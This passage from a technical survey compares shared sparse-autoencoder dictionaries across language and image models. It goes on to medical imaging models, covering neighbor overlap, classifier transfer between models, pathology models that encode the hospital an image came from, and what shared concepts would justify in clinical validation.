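Activating the same dictionary entries in two models can by itself produce a high correlation between the entries' strengths, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the models share concepts. Suppose the program activates an entry in both models on the same 1% of tokens, and a separate coin toss for each model sets its strength to 1 or 3. The two strengths are unrelated when the entry is active, but their correlation over all tokens is 0.80 because both are zero on the other 99%.

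Selecting each model's entries separately before comparing them is fairer. In the example with two models and three entries, joint selection activates entry 1 in both models, which hides the fact that separate selection would activate entry 2 in P and entry 1 in Q. The table shows the median correlation of an entry's strengths across pairs of the four language models, on text not used in training.

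| Dictionary | All models choose together | Each model chooses alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| USAE | – | 0.00 |
| Separate dictionaries, best match for each entry | – | 0.43 |

SPARC has the highest correlation when the models select entries together, but it falls far behind SharedSAE when each model selects its own. SPARC's median correlation in the second case is zero, which exaggerates the problem. When Gemma selected alone, it used only about 7,700 of SPARC's entries, while OLMo-2 used about 31,000. On the entries Gemma used, its activation strengths had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.77 with those of the other models. The median is zero because most of the remaining entries are rarely active, and the other three models differ in how they use them.

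SPARC and USAE also had shorter training runs in this test than in the comparison of explained variance. To reduce the effect of rare entries, Ognev and colleagues took an equal number of each dictionary's most-used entries and found the 50 tokens on which each entry was strongest in each model. Two models typically shared 33 of these 50 tokens for SharedSAE, 28 for USAE, 19 for SPARC and 13 for matched separate dictionaries. SharedSAE still came first, but its lead over USAE was much smaller than in the correlations.

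The 0.79 is close to the 0.77 that the researchers got by matching two dictionaries trained for Qwen3 with different seeds. But SharedSAE trains its encoders to agree, and the two Qwen3 dictionaries had no such training, so the similar scores don't show that different language models agree as well as one model agrees with itself.

Letting each model choose its dictionary entries alone removes the agreement that the vote imposes during the test, but not the agreement that the encoders learned earlier. In the early version, removing the cross-reconstruction loss hardly changed how well the dictionary explained each model, but it lowered the correlation of entries from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the number of top tokens that the models shared. The loss therefore causes some of the measured sharing.

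The dictionary learned only from a collection of educational web pages, but the correlation was still 0.72 on Wikipedia articles, so the agreement is not merely an artifact of training. However, each encoder is in effect a large set of linear probes, trained so that probe 12 on one model gives similar readings to probe 12 on another. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that the same properties can be read from all four models than that the models arrange those properties in the same way. The angles between entries' directions had a correlation of 0.31 across models, against 0.00 for shuffled entries.

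### Do shared entries mean and do the same thing?

If entries are shared, a description written for one model should fit the others. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 entries and scored how clearly each description picked out the text that activated the entry. Only 17% of the descriptions were clear in at least one model, but those had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four. The separate dictionaries also had few clear descriptions, so the problem is not specific to sharing.

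A second test gave better results on easier material. The researchers chose 90 entries that all four models used often and with similar strengths, and obtained a separate description of each entry from each model's examples. For 88 of the 90, the four descriptions named the same concept.

Agreement was lower for the entries' effects on model output. Adding an entry's direction to a model's representation makes some next tokens more likely. For a typical entry, two models shared 19% of their 30 most strongly promoted tokens, compared with none for mismatched entries. This probably understates the agreement, because the same concept can promote different words in different models. For example, an entry for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with a similar meaning in Qwen3.

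The researchers also used 12 entries to steer the models' writing. At a moderate steering strength, these entries raised the share of texts containing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random entries changed it by at most 4. Entries for broad topics such as geology worked in several models, but entries that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never did. An entry can therefore respond to the same text in two models but affect their writing differently.

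### Attaching new models

Ognev and colleagues can freeze the finished dictionary and attach a new model by training only an encoder and a decoder for that model. The original four models determine which entries are active in half of the training steps, and the new model alone determines them in the other half. The existing entries and their descriptions stay the same.

To test this, they trained each dictionary on three of the four models and then attached the fourth. For the attached models, these dictionaries explained on average 97.9% as much variance as separate dictionaries trained for the same length of time. They explained 94% to 96% as much as the separate dictionaries in the table above, which were trained for longer. Concept strengths in the attached models correlated with those in the original models as well as if the dictionary had been trained on all four together.

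This is stronger evidence than the correlations among the original models, because the entries could not adapt to a model added later. The method also worked for a chat version of Llama, for Qwen3.5-2B, where most layers use a different form of attention, and for Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer had no model in the original set. The new encoder is still trained to match the existing entries, so this result also shows only what can be read from a model. A linear map from the new model to one of the originals did much worse, explaining about 70% as much variance as a separate dictionary.

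### Shared and private parts

None of these designs sets aside room for concepts that only one model has. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, add a private dictionary for each model. They first convert all representations to the same number of coordinates with fixed random maps. One encoder then serves every model, and each entry j has a gate g_j between 0 and 1. The gate sends a fraction g_j of the entry's strength to a decoder that all the models share and the remaining 1 − g_j to the model's private decoder:

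ĥ_m = D_shared(g ⊙ z_m) + D_private,m((1 − g) ⊙ z_m)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the lists. Training penalizes g_j(1 − g_j), which is largest when g_j is 0.5, so the gates move toward fully shared or fully private. Other loss terms encourage the shared part to rebuild as much as possible alone and to have similar strengths in all the models. Unlike in SharedSAE, a shared entry has exactly the same direction for every model.

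On three image models, Zhu and Luo's full dictionary explained 60% of the variance and its shared part alone explained 54%, while a separate dictionary for each model explained 71%. The 54% measures how well a model's representation can be rebuilt from its own concept strengths. Zhu and Luo compare it with 41% for SPARC and 20% for USAE and conclude that their shared part is better, but those two figures measure rebuilding from a different model's strengths, which is harder.

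A search test measures the agreement more directly. The test used four image models and 5,000 photographs. It took the shared part of a photograph's representation in one model and searched for the same photograph among all 5,000 in another model. The correct photograph came first 3% of the time and was among the first ten 11% of the time. By chance, these rates would be 0.02% and 0.2%, so the shared part aligns the models, but only loosely.

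The split between shared and private concepts also depends on the settings, so the 54% does not measure how much the models have in common. Zhu and Luo found that too strong a penalty on the gates badly damages the alignment, and they know of no principled way to choose its strength.

### When the loss mislabels an entry

Minder and colleagues found a more specific way a training loss can produce the wrong label. The original crosscoder penalizes each entry by its strength times the combined length of its two directions. Suppose the base and chat models both represent a property, with a strength of 3 and directions of length 1. One shared entry has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two private entries, one for each model, have a total penalty of 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. Because the penalty does not favor the shared entry, a shared property can show up as two private ones.

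The penalty can also shrink an entry's direction for the base model to zero when the property is present but weak in that model. The entry then looks specific to the chat model, and the base model's share of the property becomes part of the reconstruction error.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take the direction of an apparently chat-only entry and calculate how much of it best helps rebuild the base model's representations. They divide that amount by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 confirms that the entry is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 apparently chat-only entries failed this test.

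The problems nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active entries. Two private entries count as two toward this limit, while a single shared entry counts as one. The new crosscoder found more entries that really were specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and reasons to refuse a request.

A limit on active entries can cause the opposite mistake, making two private concepts look like a shared one. Suppose one X-ray model represents chest tubes, another represents collapsed lungs, and the two nearly always appear together in the training images. Two private entries would count twice toward the limit, but a single entry with the tube direction in one model and the lung direction in the other would count only once, so training would favor it. Minder and colleagues' test would not find this error,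 because they apply it to entries that already look private.

SharedSAE's training also discourages private entries, because an entry useful to only one model takes up one of the 128 places for all four. Ognev and colleagues looked for private entries among those with the lowest correlations and confirmed only 24, 21 of them Gemma's. Given this training pressure, the small number does not show that the models have few private concepts.

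### What the dictionaries leave out

Private concepts may also be in the part of the representations that the dictionary fails to rebuild. SharedSAE leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained, and the gated dictionary about 40%. Like a dictionary for a single model, a shared dictionary can rebuild representations well on average yet lack an entry for something rare, such as an uncommon disease.

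SharedSAE has two separate entries for the word "United", so the number of shared entries is not the number of shared concepts. Three SharedSAE dictionaries trained with different seeds explained almost the same amount of variance, but they may still contain different entries.

The experiments so far cover a narrow range of models. SharedSAE's four original models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained and tested the dictionary on English text, mostly at one depth in each network, and attached only one chat model to it. Zhu and Luo tested only image models, on ImageNet photographs, and leave open whether their design would work for language models or for images with less visual regularity.

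## Measured agreement between medical imaging models

The shared dictionaries described so far cover everyday photographs and text. For medical images, much of the evidence comes from a preprint by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who measured neighbor overlap and moved diagnostic classifiers from one model to another. They compared public models and then trained their own, which let them change one factor at a time. They set decision rules for their four main hypotheses before computing the results, but amended two of the rules after first applying them.

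### Public models share few neighbors

The 18 public models have between 7 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Some learned from medical images, such as chest X-rays or tissue slides, and others from everyday photographs. The researchers ran all of them on five types of medical image and computed the neighbor overlap for each of the 153 pairs of models. For comparison, they computed each model's overlap with an untrained network. For every image type, they counted the nearest 0.4% of images as neighbors, which is ten in a set of 2,500, so the overlap expected by chance was always 0.004.

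| Type of image | Number of images | Overlap between public models | Overlap with an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 20,000 | 0.092 | 0.036 |
| Tissue samples | 20,000 | 0.301 | 0.131 |
| Skin lesions | 5,987 | 0.163 | 0.069 |
| Retinal photographs | 3,738 | 0.146 | 0.099 |
| Mammograms | 2,500 | 0.091 | 0.057 |

On a smaller set of 2,500 chest X-rays, agreement between pairs of public models averaged 0.091, so two models shared fewer than one of an image's ten nearest neighbors on average. That is far above chance, but so is the untrained network's 0.036, which probably comes from similarities in the images' pixels. On retinal photographs, the confidence intervals for the public models and the untrained network overlapped, so the study could not establish that training added any agreement there.

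The result here also depends on the choice of score. The public models were more similar to one another than to the untrained network on all five types of image when measured by linear CKA, but on only one type when measured by Procrustes distance.

Some of the agreement comes from shared training recipes or starting weights. For every type of image, the most similar pair of models had at least one of these in common. The pathology models UNI and Phikon-v2, for example, both learned from tissue slides using DINOv2, a self-distillation method. They had an overlap of 0.603 on tissue samples and were also the most similar pair on chest X-rays (0.245).

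Larger models shared more neighbors with the other models, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. On chest X-rays, the correlation between a model's size and its average overlap with the others was 0.58. But larger models also have longer representations, and controlling for length reduced the correlation to 0.27, which was no longer significant. With only 18 models, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

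Agreement between image and text models was weaker still. The researchers gave the X-rays' written reports to seven text models and compared the neighbors in these models with those in the image models. The overlap was 0.013, compared with 0.008 when an untrained network processed the images. Reports omit so much of the image that a low overlap is unsurprising, but it gives little support to the idea that medical image and text models are approaching a common representation.

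### The effect of the training objective

To find out why models disagree, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained 101 models of their own. In the main experiment, they trained transformers on the same 121,135 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using two model sizes and three seeds for each of five training objectives. All these models started from the weights of DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, so the seed affected only the other random parts of training.

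They then measured overlap on 2,500 X-rays from patients whose images were not used in training. The table gives the results for the smaller size. The last column is the average AUROC of linear classifiers for 14 findings.

| Objective | Overlap between two seeds | Overlap with a model trained from random weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label supervision | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.797 |
| Masked reconstruction | 0.411 | 0.053 | 0.776 |
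| Self-distillation | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.782 |
| Contrastive, two views of an image | 0.606 | 0.298 | 0.734 |
| Contrastive, image and report | 0.653 | 0.245 | 0.825 |

Two models trained on the same labels and differing only in seed shared fewer than one of ten neighbors. Models with different objectives shared more, with an average overlap of 0.091. Under the other four objectives, two models differing only in seed shared four to seven of ten neighbors.

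The gap between label supervision and the other objectives persisted when the researchers changed the set-up. With the larger networks, the overlap between seeds was 0.068 under label supervision and 0.419 to 0.587 under the other objectives. With a different training recipe and 180,300 X-rays, it was 0.100 for networks trained on labels, 0.668 for those trained on images with reports and 0.802 for those trained on two views of an image. A small and a large network trained with the same objective also agreed least under label supervision (0.057, against 0.354 to 0.497).

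In the main experiment, the models trained with labels agreed least and those trained with reports agreed most, although both labels and reports come from clinicians. This contradicts a common expectation that clinical supervision draws models toward one clinically meaningful representation. More detailed labels did not improve agreement either. On bedside X-rays from a hospital in Aachen, the researchers trained models to predict whether a finding was present, how severe it was or which side it was on. Two models of the same type, trained from different random seeds, shared only 0.047 to 0.094 of their neighbors.

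Training a model to predict 13 findings may leave most of its representation free to vary, whereas masked reconstruction must preserve detail and contrastive learning constrains where each image lies relative to many others. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data in which 32 signal values were mixed with 128 irrelevant ones. Pairs of small networks that learned to reconstruct the data, or to remove noise from it, shared 0.384 to 0.631 of their neighbors, depending on the strength of the signal. Pairs that learned to predict a label shared only 0.123 to 0.389, even when the signal fully determined the label. This supports the explanation, but the artificial data contained much irrelevant variation by design, and real X-rays may differ.

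For contrastive learning on two views of an image, the seed affected the overlap between models more than the choice of training patients did. The overlap was 0.780 for two models with the same seed but entirely different patients, 0.594 for two with the same patients but different seeds, and 0.590 when both differed.

### How far the result holds

Starting every model from DINOv3 makes the comparison fair, but it may also account for much of the agreement. For each objective, the researchers trained another small model from random weights and compared it with the models that started from DINOv3. It overlapped with the models of its own objective much less than those models overlapped with each other across seeds (see table), except under label supervision, where both overlaps were low. When training started from random weights, masked reconstruction no longer had higher overlap than label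 supervision.

That comparison is limited because the models trained from random weights had a slightly different design and most were less accurate. There was also only one per objective, so it is unknown how much two with the same objective would agree. The models that started from DINOv3 moved away from it, sharing only 0.033 to 0.146 of their neighbors with the original, but their common start could still have led them to similar solutions. The high overlaps are therefore most relevant to a developer who retrains a model from the same starting weights.

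The result was also less clear for tissue samples. The researchers had set a rule in advance for what counted as an effect of the objective. They averaged the overlap between seeds for each objective, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages had to exceed the largest spread between seed pairs within any one objective. Four of five settings met this rule. The exception was the larger network on tissue samples, where label supervision still had the lowest average (0.360), but the other averages were only slightly higher, at 0.371 to 0.468. One of the three masked-reconstruction models overlapped by 0.365 and 0.376 with the other two, which overlapped by 0.664 with each other. The spread within that objective was therefore 0.299, which exceeded the gap of 0.108 between objectives.

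With three seeds, a single unusual training run can decide the outcome. The statistical support is also modest in some of the settings that met the rule. When the researchers shuffled the objectives among the models, p was 0.035 and 0.043 for the two network sizes in the main chest experiment, 0.057 for the smaller network on tissue samples, and 0.088 for the second chest recipe.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured the effect of the training objective only with neighbor overlap and a related neighbor-based score. The effect could look different under CKA, RSA or the Procrustes distance. For example, CKA might be high if label-trained X-ray models shared the few strong directions that separate the findings, even if their neighbors differed.

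### Agreement and accuracy

Models that agreed more with others were not more accurate. Among the models in the table, those trained with labels were the least alike but the second most accurate, while those trained on two views of an image were the second most alike but the least accurate. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its average overlap with the others ranged from −0.48 to 0.57 across the four groups of trained models and was not significant in any of them.

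Among the public models, similarity to the other models was not significantly related to accuracy either (−0.19). Three models developed for medical images, RAD-DINO, BiomedCLIP and TorchXRayVision, were among the four most accurate on chest X-rays and among the four least similar to the rest. A hospital that picked the model most similar to the others would not have chosen any of these three.

### Which images the models agree on

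Models agree about some X-rays more than others. For each of 2,500 chest X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues averaged the overlap across all 153 pairs of public models. They then tested how well four kinds of information predicted this average. The middle column below gives the share of variance each kind explains alone, and the last column gives the share it adds to the other three.

| Information about the X-ray | Explained alone | Added to the rest |
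|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 0.483 | 0.138 |
| View (direction of the X-ray beam) | 0.359 | 0.017 |
| Sex and age | 0.154 | 0.014 |
| The 14 findings | 0.104 | 0.007 |

An X-ray's origin predicted agreement between models much better than the patient's findings did. This analysis shows which images the models agree on, but not which properties the models use to compare images.

Some of the overlap may come from models recognizing a type of X-ray, without any agreement about disease. Overlap was highest, at 0.334, on children's X-rays from a Vietnamese hospital, which made up only 38 of the 2,500 images. If two models only recognized these images as a group, and each chose ten neighbors at random from the other 37, their overlap would still average 0.27, so recognizing the group could explain most of the agreement on these images.

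Public models encode technical details such as the scanner's manufacturer. On X-rays from 79 American sites, a linear classifier using the models' representations identified the manufacturer 86% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common one. Yet no pair of models agreed significantly more or less on images from one manufacturer than on images from several.

Shared training data does not seem to explain the agreement either. Three of the public models were trained on the Boston X-rays, according to their documentation. The Aachen X-rays were released after all the public models, yet the overlap on them was almost the same as on the Boston X-rays (a difference of −0.003).

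The researchers also combined the public models into one average arrangement of the 14 findings. Findings that often appear in the same X-ray were close together, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with the 0.18 that the overlap in cases would produce by itself. The distances between findings were almost unrelated to their places in the standard medical classification of diseases. The arrangement the models share may therefore reflect which findings occur together more than how doctors classify them.

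### Moving a classifier to another model

Few shared neighbors might suggest that a classifier built on one model would fail on another, and without adjustment it does. Among the public models, 66 ordered pairs have representations of equal length, so a classifier built on one model can run directly on the other's representations. The average AUROC was 0.506, about what guessing would give.

With a linear map, the old classifier can work on the new model's representations without being changed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues ran the same unlabeled X-rays through both models and used least squares to fit a map from the new model's representations to the old model's. They tested this for 14 findings and all 306 ordered pairs of public models. The table shows the AUROC after the transfer, divided by the AUROC on the old model.

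| Unlabeled X-rays used to fit the map | Share of AUROC kept |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.937 |
| 4,096 | 0.987 |
| 8,192 | 1.008 |
| 25,000 | 1.024 |

The lower figure for 2,048 images is probably due to overfitting, since some of these representations contain 1,536 numbers each. With enough images, a transferred classifier often did better than the original. A classifier for fluid around the lungs had an AUROC of 0.886 on RAD-DINO and 0.894 after transfer to MedGemma, a medical model from Google. A new classifier fitted to MedGemma with up to 25,000 labeled X-rays reached 0.891. Across all pairs and findings, transferred classifiers scored 0.011 higher on average than newly fitted ones, possibly because the map removes some of the detail that a new classifier would overfit.

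A ratio of AUROCs can make a weak result look better than it is, because guessing already gives 0.5. If the original AUROC is 0.75, guessing retains 0.67 of it. The linear maps did well even allowing for this, since retaining 0.987 of 0.75 means losing only 0.01. Relative representations, with 1,024 X-rays as anchors, did much worse. They retained 0.866 of the AUROC, and fitting a new classifier worked better once about 200 labeled X-rays were available.

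The results also varied between models. Classifiers from TorchXRayVision kept the smallest share of their AUROC, about 0.93, and lost some accuracy on every other model. TorchXRayVision is the only public model in the study that learned from labels, but it is also the smallest and the only convolutional network, so the cause is unclear.

In this test, the X-rays used to fit the maps and those used to test them came from the same six datasets. The 0.987 therefore does not show how well a map would work at a hospital that had contributed no images. The researchers did test classifiers fitted on relative representations across hospitals. When they moved these classifiers from the Boston X-rays to other datasets, average AUROC fell by 0.077 at Stanford and by 0.151 on the Vietnamese children's X-rays, but it barely changed on two other datasets.

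### Severity and side

A radiology report also states how severe a finding is and which side of the body it is on. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested whether a transfer preserves this information, using 50,000 bedside X-rays from Aachen for which radiologists had recorded severity and side.

| What the classifier predicts | AUROC before transfer | After transfer through a linear map |
|---|---|---|
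| Finding present or absent | 0.767 | 0.787 |
| Moderate or worse, against mild | 0.645 | 0.674 |
| Right side only, against left only | 0.730 | 0.705 |

Classifiers for which side a finding is on lost little performance on average when transferred, but they matched a newly fitted classifier in only 386 of 918 cases (42%). Classifiers for whether a finding is present matched one in 1,353 of 1,530 cases (88%). Severity classifiers transferred well, although their AUROC of 0.67 was poor to begin with.

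The new model limits what a transfer can achieve, because a linear map cannot supply information that the model does not represent. Linear classifiers distinguished left from right with an AUROC of about 0.9 on four models trained on medical images, but only 0.63 to 0.69 on four general-purpose models. The transfer worked when both models encoded the side well. A classifier for the side of a collapsed area of lung had an AUROC of 0.893 on RAD-DINO and 0.915 after transfer to MedGemma.

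Relative representations lost most of the information about side (left or right), with an AUROC of 0.572 after transfer. Getting the side wrong can seriously harm a patient, so a good average over findings is not enough to show that a transfer method is safe.

### Why few shared neighbors and good transfer are compatible

A classifier for one finding uses a single direction in the representation space, while an image's nearest neighbors depend on every direction. Suppose two models each store 100 properties with equal strength, of which one, fluid around the lungs, is the same in both and the other 99 are unrelated. A linear map can then transfer the fluid classifier perfectly from one model to the other, but an image's neighbors will be almost entirely different in the two models, because 99% of the variation that determines distance is not shared.

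The same pattern can occur when two models contain identical information at different strengths, as models A and C did. Good transfer for 14 findings does not show whether the rest of the information differs only in strength or is different altogether.

The models with different objectives provide direct evidence that classifiers can transfer between models without agreement about neighbors. The researchers transferred classifiers between pairs of these models using relative representations and measured what fraction of the AUROC above 0.5 remained. Pairs of label-trained models kept about 0.6 of it, even though they share almost no neighbors. That is more than the 0.525 kept by pairs trained on two views of an image, which share most of their neighbors.

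Agreement may still make transfer somewhat easier. Among the public models, pairs with more shared neighbors tended to keep more of their AUROC through the linear map, with a correlation of 0.63. The researchers added this analysis after setting their rules. The relevant rule concerned relative representations, where the correlation was 0.24 and not significant. After first computing the statistical test for this rule, they replaced it with one that accounts for each model appearing in 17 pairs. The original test was more lenient and would have counted the result as a success.

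### Comparison with two radiologists

A model's nearest neighbors would be useful to doctors if they were clinically similar cases. To test this, a radiologist reviewed 300 sets of three chest X-rays. In each set, the radiologist chose which of two images was clinically more similar to the third, considering the findings and ignoring incidental features. A second radiologist judged 100 of the sets. A model's choice was the image closer to the third in the model's representation space.

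The two radiologists made the same choice in 73 of 100 sets. The public models matched the first radiologist's choices 43% to 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. No model did significantly better than chance, and two did significantly worse. The models trained on labels in the controlled study did no better, at 44% to 52%.

Some of the questions may have had no good answer, because the researchers drew the images at random. Exactly one of the two candidates shared a labeled finding with the third image in only 77 of the 300 sets. The models did not do significantly better on those sets, but 77 is too few to detect a small preference. Both radiologists also worked in the same department. Despite these limits, the test is consistent with the other results. Linear classifiers can detect findings in these models, but the findings have little influence on which X-rays lie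 close together.

### Six pathology models

In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) used the rank-correlation version of RSA to compare six pathology models on 50,000 small image patches from 1,000 tissue slides of breast, lung and colon cancers. They also measured how much the distances between patches depended on the slide each patch came from and on the cancer type.

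| Model | Learned from | Average RSA with the other five | Dependence on slide | Dependence on cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prov-GigaPath | Images | 0.523 | 0.762 | 0.138 |
| CONCH | Images and text | 0.463 | 0.596 | 0.135 |
| KEEP | Images and text | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.210 |
| PLIP | Images and text | 0.448 | 0.700 | 0.152 |
| UNI2 | Images | 0.421 | 0.751 | 0.144 |
| Virchow2 | Images | 0.419 | 0.615 | 0.120 |

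Models trained with the same method were not always similar. UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, which both use DINOv2, were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.555. But Virchow2 also uses DINOv2, and it was less similar to UNI2 than to any other model. CONCH and KEEP learned from images with text, but both were most similar to Prov-GigaPath, which learned from images alone. Mishra and Lotter suggest that differences in data or training settings could be responsible, but they compared finished public models and could not separate these causes.

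Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found almost the opposite for one of these pairs, UNI2 and Virchow2, which had the highest neighbor overlap of all pairs on tissue samples, at 0.609. The two studies used different images, and two models can give a patch the same nearest neighbors but different distances to patches farther away. Mishra and Lotter used Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to the length of a representation. When they switched to a correlation-based distance, UNI2's average similarity to the other models rose from 0.421 to 0.527. Whether models with the same recipe are alike therefore depends partly on how similarity is defined.

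The last two columns of the table use Cliff's delta, which is 0 if the grouping makes no difference to the distances and 1 if every distance within a group is smaller than every distance between groups. A value of 0.762 means two patches from different slides were further apart than two from the same slide in about 88% of comparisons. For cancer type, the figure was at most about 60%. Some of the dependence on slides is biological, because patches from one slide come from one patient, but some comes from the dyes used to stain the tissue. When Mishra and Lotter standardized the colors, the dependence on slides fell by 5.5% to 20.5%, depending on the model.

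Dependence on slides could also raise the similarity between models, because two models that both group patches by slide will agree on many distances. Mishra and Lotter suggest this as a reason for Prov-GigaPath's high average similarity to other models. They also note that classifiers built on such models usually identify tumor types well, even though cancer type has little effect on distance.

### Concepts inside individual medical models

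Similarity scores and classifiers for known findings cannot reveal concepts that nobody thought to test. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, looked for such concepts in two models with different architectures, the biomedical BiomedParse and the general-purpose DINOv3. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on each model, using 909,873 slices from CT and MRI scans.

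A few dictionary entries contained much of the anatomical information. The full representations of both models identified anatomical structures with an AUROC of about 0.91, while ten dictionary entries alone reached about 0.80 for BiomedParse and 0.75 for DINOv3. Dictionaries for an untrained version of BiomedParse never exceeded 0.65, although some reconstructed its representations very well. The anatomical information therefore came from training, and good reconstruction alone does not show that it is present.

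To name the entries, the researchers showed a vision-language model the images that most strongly activated each one. Its descriptions mentioned the scan type, viewing plane, body part and sometimes the patient's age or sex. The researchers then had a separate run of the same model choose the right description for each entry from five options. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 DINOv3 entries and 70 of 100 BiomedParse entries, compared with 20 expected by chance. These were the 100 entries from each dictionary that responded most consistently to particular organs, so the typical entry is probably harder to describe.

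The researchers used each model's dictionary to search for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient. DINOv3's dictionary had entries specific to abdominal CT, and the search returned suitable images. BiomedParse's best matches mixed CT with MRI, and the search returned images of the chest. This was a single query, and the difference could come from the dictionaries instead of the models. The scans also show normal anatomy, so the study provides no evidence about concepts for disease.

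Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 entries on one of its middle layers and found entries for disease. A language model described each entry, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the entry's activity, from 0 to 1, with guessing scoring about 0.5.

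Only 288 entries, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5. The clearest entries included one for the placement or removal of a chest tube (0.96) and one for a twisted or calcified aorta (0.89). Another responded to the word "however" in reports (0.93), so clear entries are not always medical. Some concepts had more than one entry, such as a raised diaphragm, which had two. The language model that wrote the descriptions was given only text, so it could have missed entries that respond to something visible in the X-ray but absent from the report.

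To test whether MAIRA-2 uses these concepts, the researchers added an entry's direction to the model's internal state while it wrote a report. This sometimes changed only the intended part of the report, but at other times it changed unrelated content or had no visible effect. A readable entry is therefore not always a reliable way to control what the model writes.

Neither study matched dictionary entries between medical models. Bouzid and colleagues examined only one model, and Wesp and colleagues left the similarity of concepts across models to future work. Both models in the second study have entries that a person would describe as parts of the body, but each description came from the images that activated that entry in its own model. Two entries, one from each model, could therefore have the same description and still respond to different images.

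## What shared concepts would justify in clinical validation

Even if two medical models each had a dictionary entry that responded to the same images, a hospital would still need to know what this proves. Suppose a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did well in clinical tests, and its developer now wants to replace the underlying foundation model. The developer shows that both the old and new models represent collapsed lungs and argues that the old tests therefore cover the new version. This argument depends on four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

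| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The models agree | A similarity score, classifier transfer or dictionary match that clearly exceeds the result for untrained or unrelated models |
| They use the same concept | Images that show the finding without its usual companions, and a test of whether changing the concept changes both models' answers |
| The concept is the medically right one | Images on which the disease and a possible shortcut lead to different answers |
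| The system is safe for these patients | Error rates, alarm thresholds and effects on care at the hospital that will use it |

The first claim does not imply the second. Stitched models worked together perfectly without sharing a concept, and a model that detects chest tubes can appear to detect collapsed lungs.

The last claim does not follow from the others either. Suppose both models detect the collapse itself, catch 90% of cases and raise a false alarm for 10% of patients without a collapsed lung. In an emergency department where 20% of the X-rays show a collapsed lung, 69% of the alarms are correct. On a ward where only 2% show one, 16% of the alarms are correct, and staff may start to ignore them.

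The third claim, that a shared concept is the medically right one, has the most direct evidence against it.

### Pathology models that encode the hospital

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in different ways, which leaves traces in the images. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested how strongly ten pathology models respond to these traces. They used 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five medical centers. For each patch, they found the 50 nearest neighbors in a model's representation space and computed

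robustness index = neighbors with the same cancer type / neighbors from the same center

with both counts added up over all patches. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h had 0.93 and Phikon-v2 had 0.74, so their neighbors matched more often by center than by cancer type.

De Jong and colleagues also traced the errors of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbors. When the classifier was wrong, they checked which centers the neighbors with the wrong cancer type came from. If the center made no difference, 20% would have come from the same center as the patch. The share was higher for every model, and for the closest such neighbors in Phikon-v2 it was over 95%. These neighbors had a different cancer type from the patch and so could not have come from the same slide, which means the model was responding to something that different slides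 from one center had in common.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2025) extended the test to 20 models and 34 medical centers and found the problem in every model. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, the hospital could be predicted from the models' representations with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

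All these models thus share two properties, tissue type and hospital, and it matters which one dominates. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) measures this for individual patches. For a tumor patch from hospital A, it compares the distance to the nearest tumor patches from another hospital with the distance to the nearest healthy patches from hospital A. The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the healthy patches are closer. The table gives results for some of the models on 20,400 lymph node patches from breast cancer patients. The accuracies are those of a nearest-neighbor classifier.

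| Model | Accuracy, tumor or normal | Accuracy, hospital | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

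CONCH and Hibou-L recognize tumors equally well, but a typical patch in Hibou-L is closer to the wrong tissue from the same hospital than to the right tissue from another. Neither evidence that both models have a concept of tumor nor a high similarity score would reveal this difference. For example, UNI2 and Virchow2 had the highest neighbor overlap of all pairs on the tissue samples that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used, yet nearly three times as many patches have a margin of zero or less in UNI2 as in Virchow2.

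DINOv2-B learned from everyday photographs, yet its representations still reveal which hospital an image came from 91% of the time. A model therefore does not need pathology training to pick up this signal, and models that share only their input images can both learn it.

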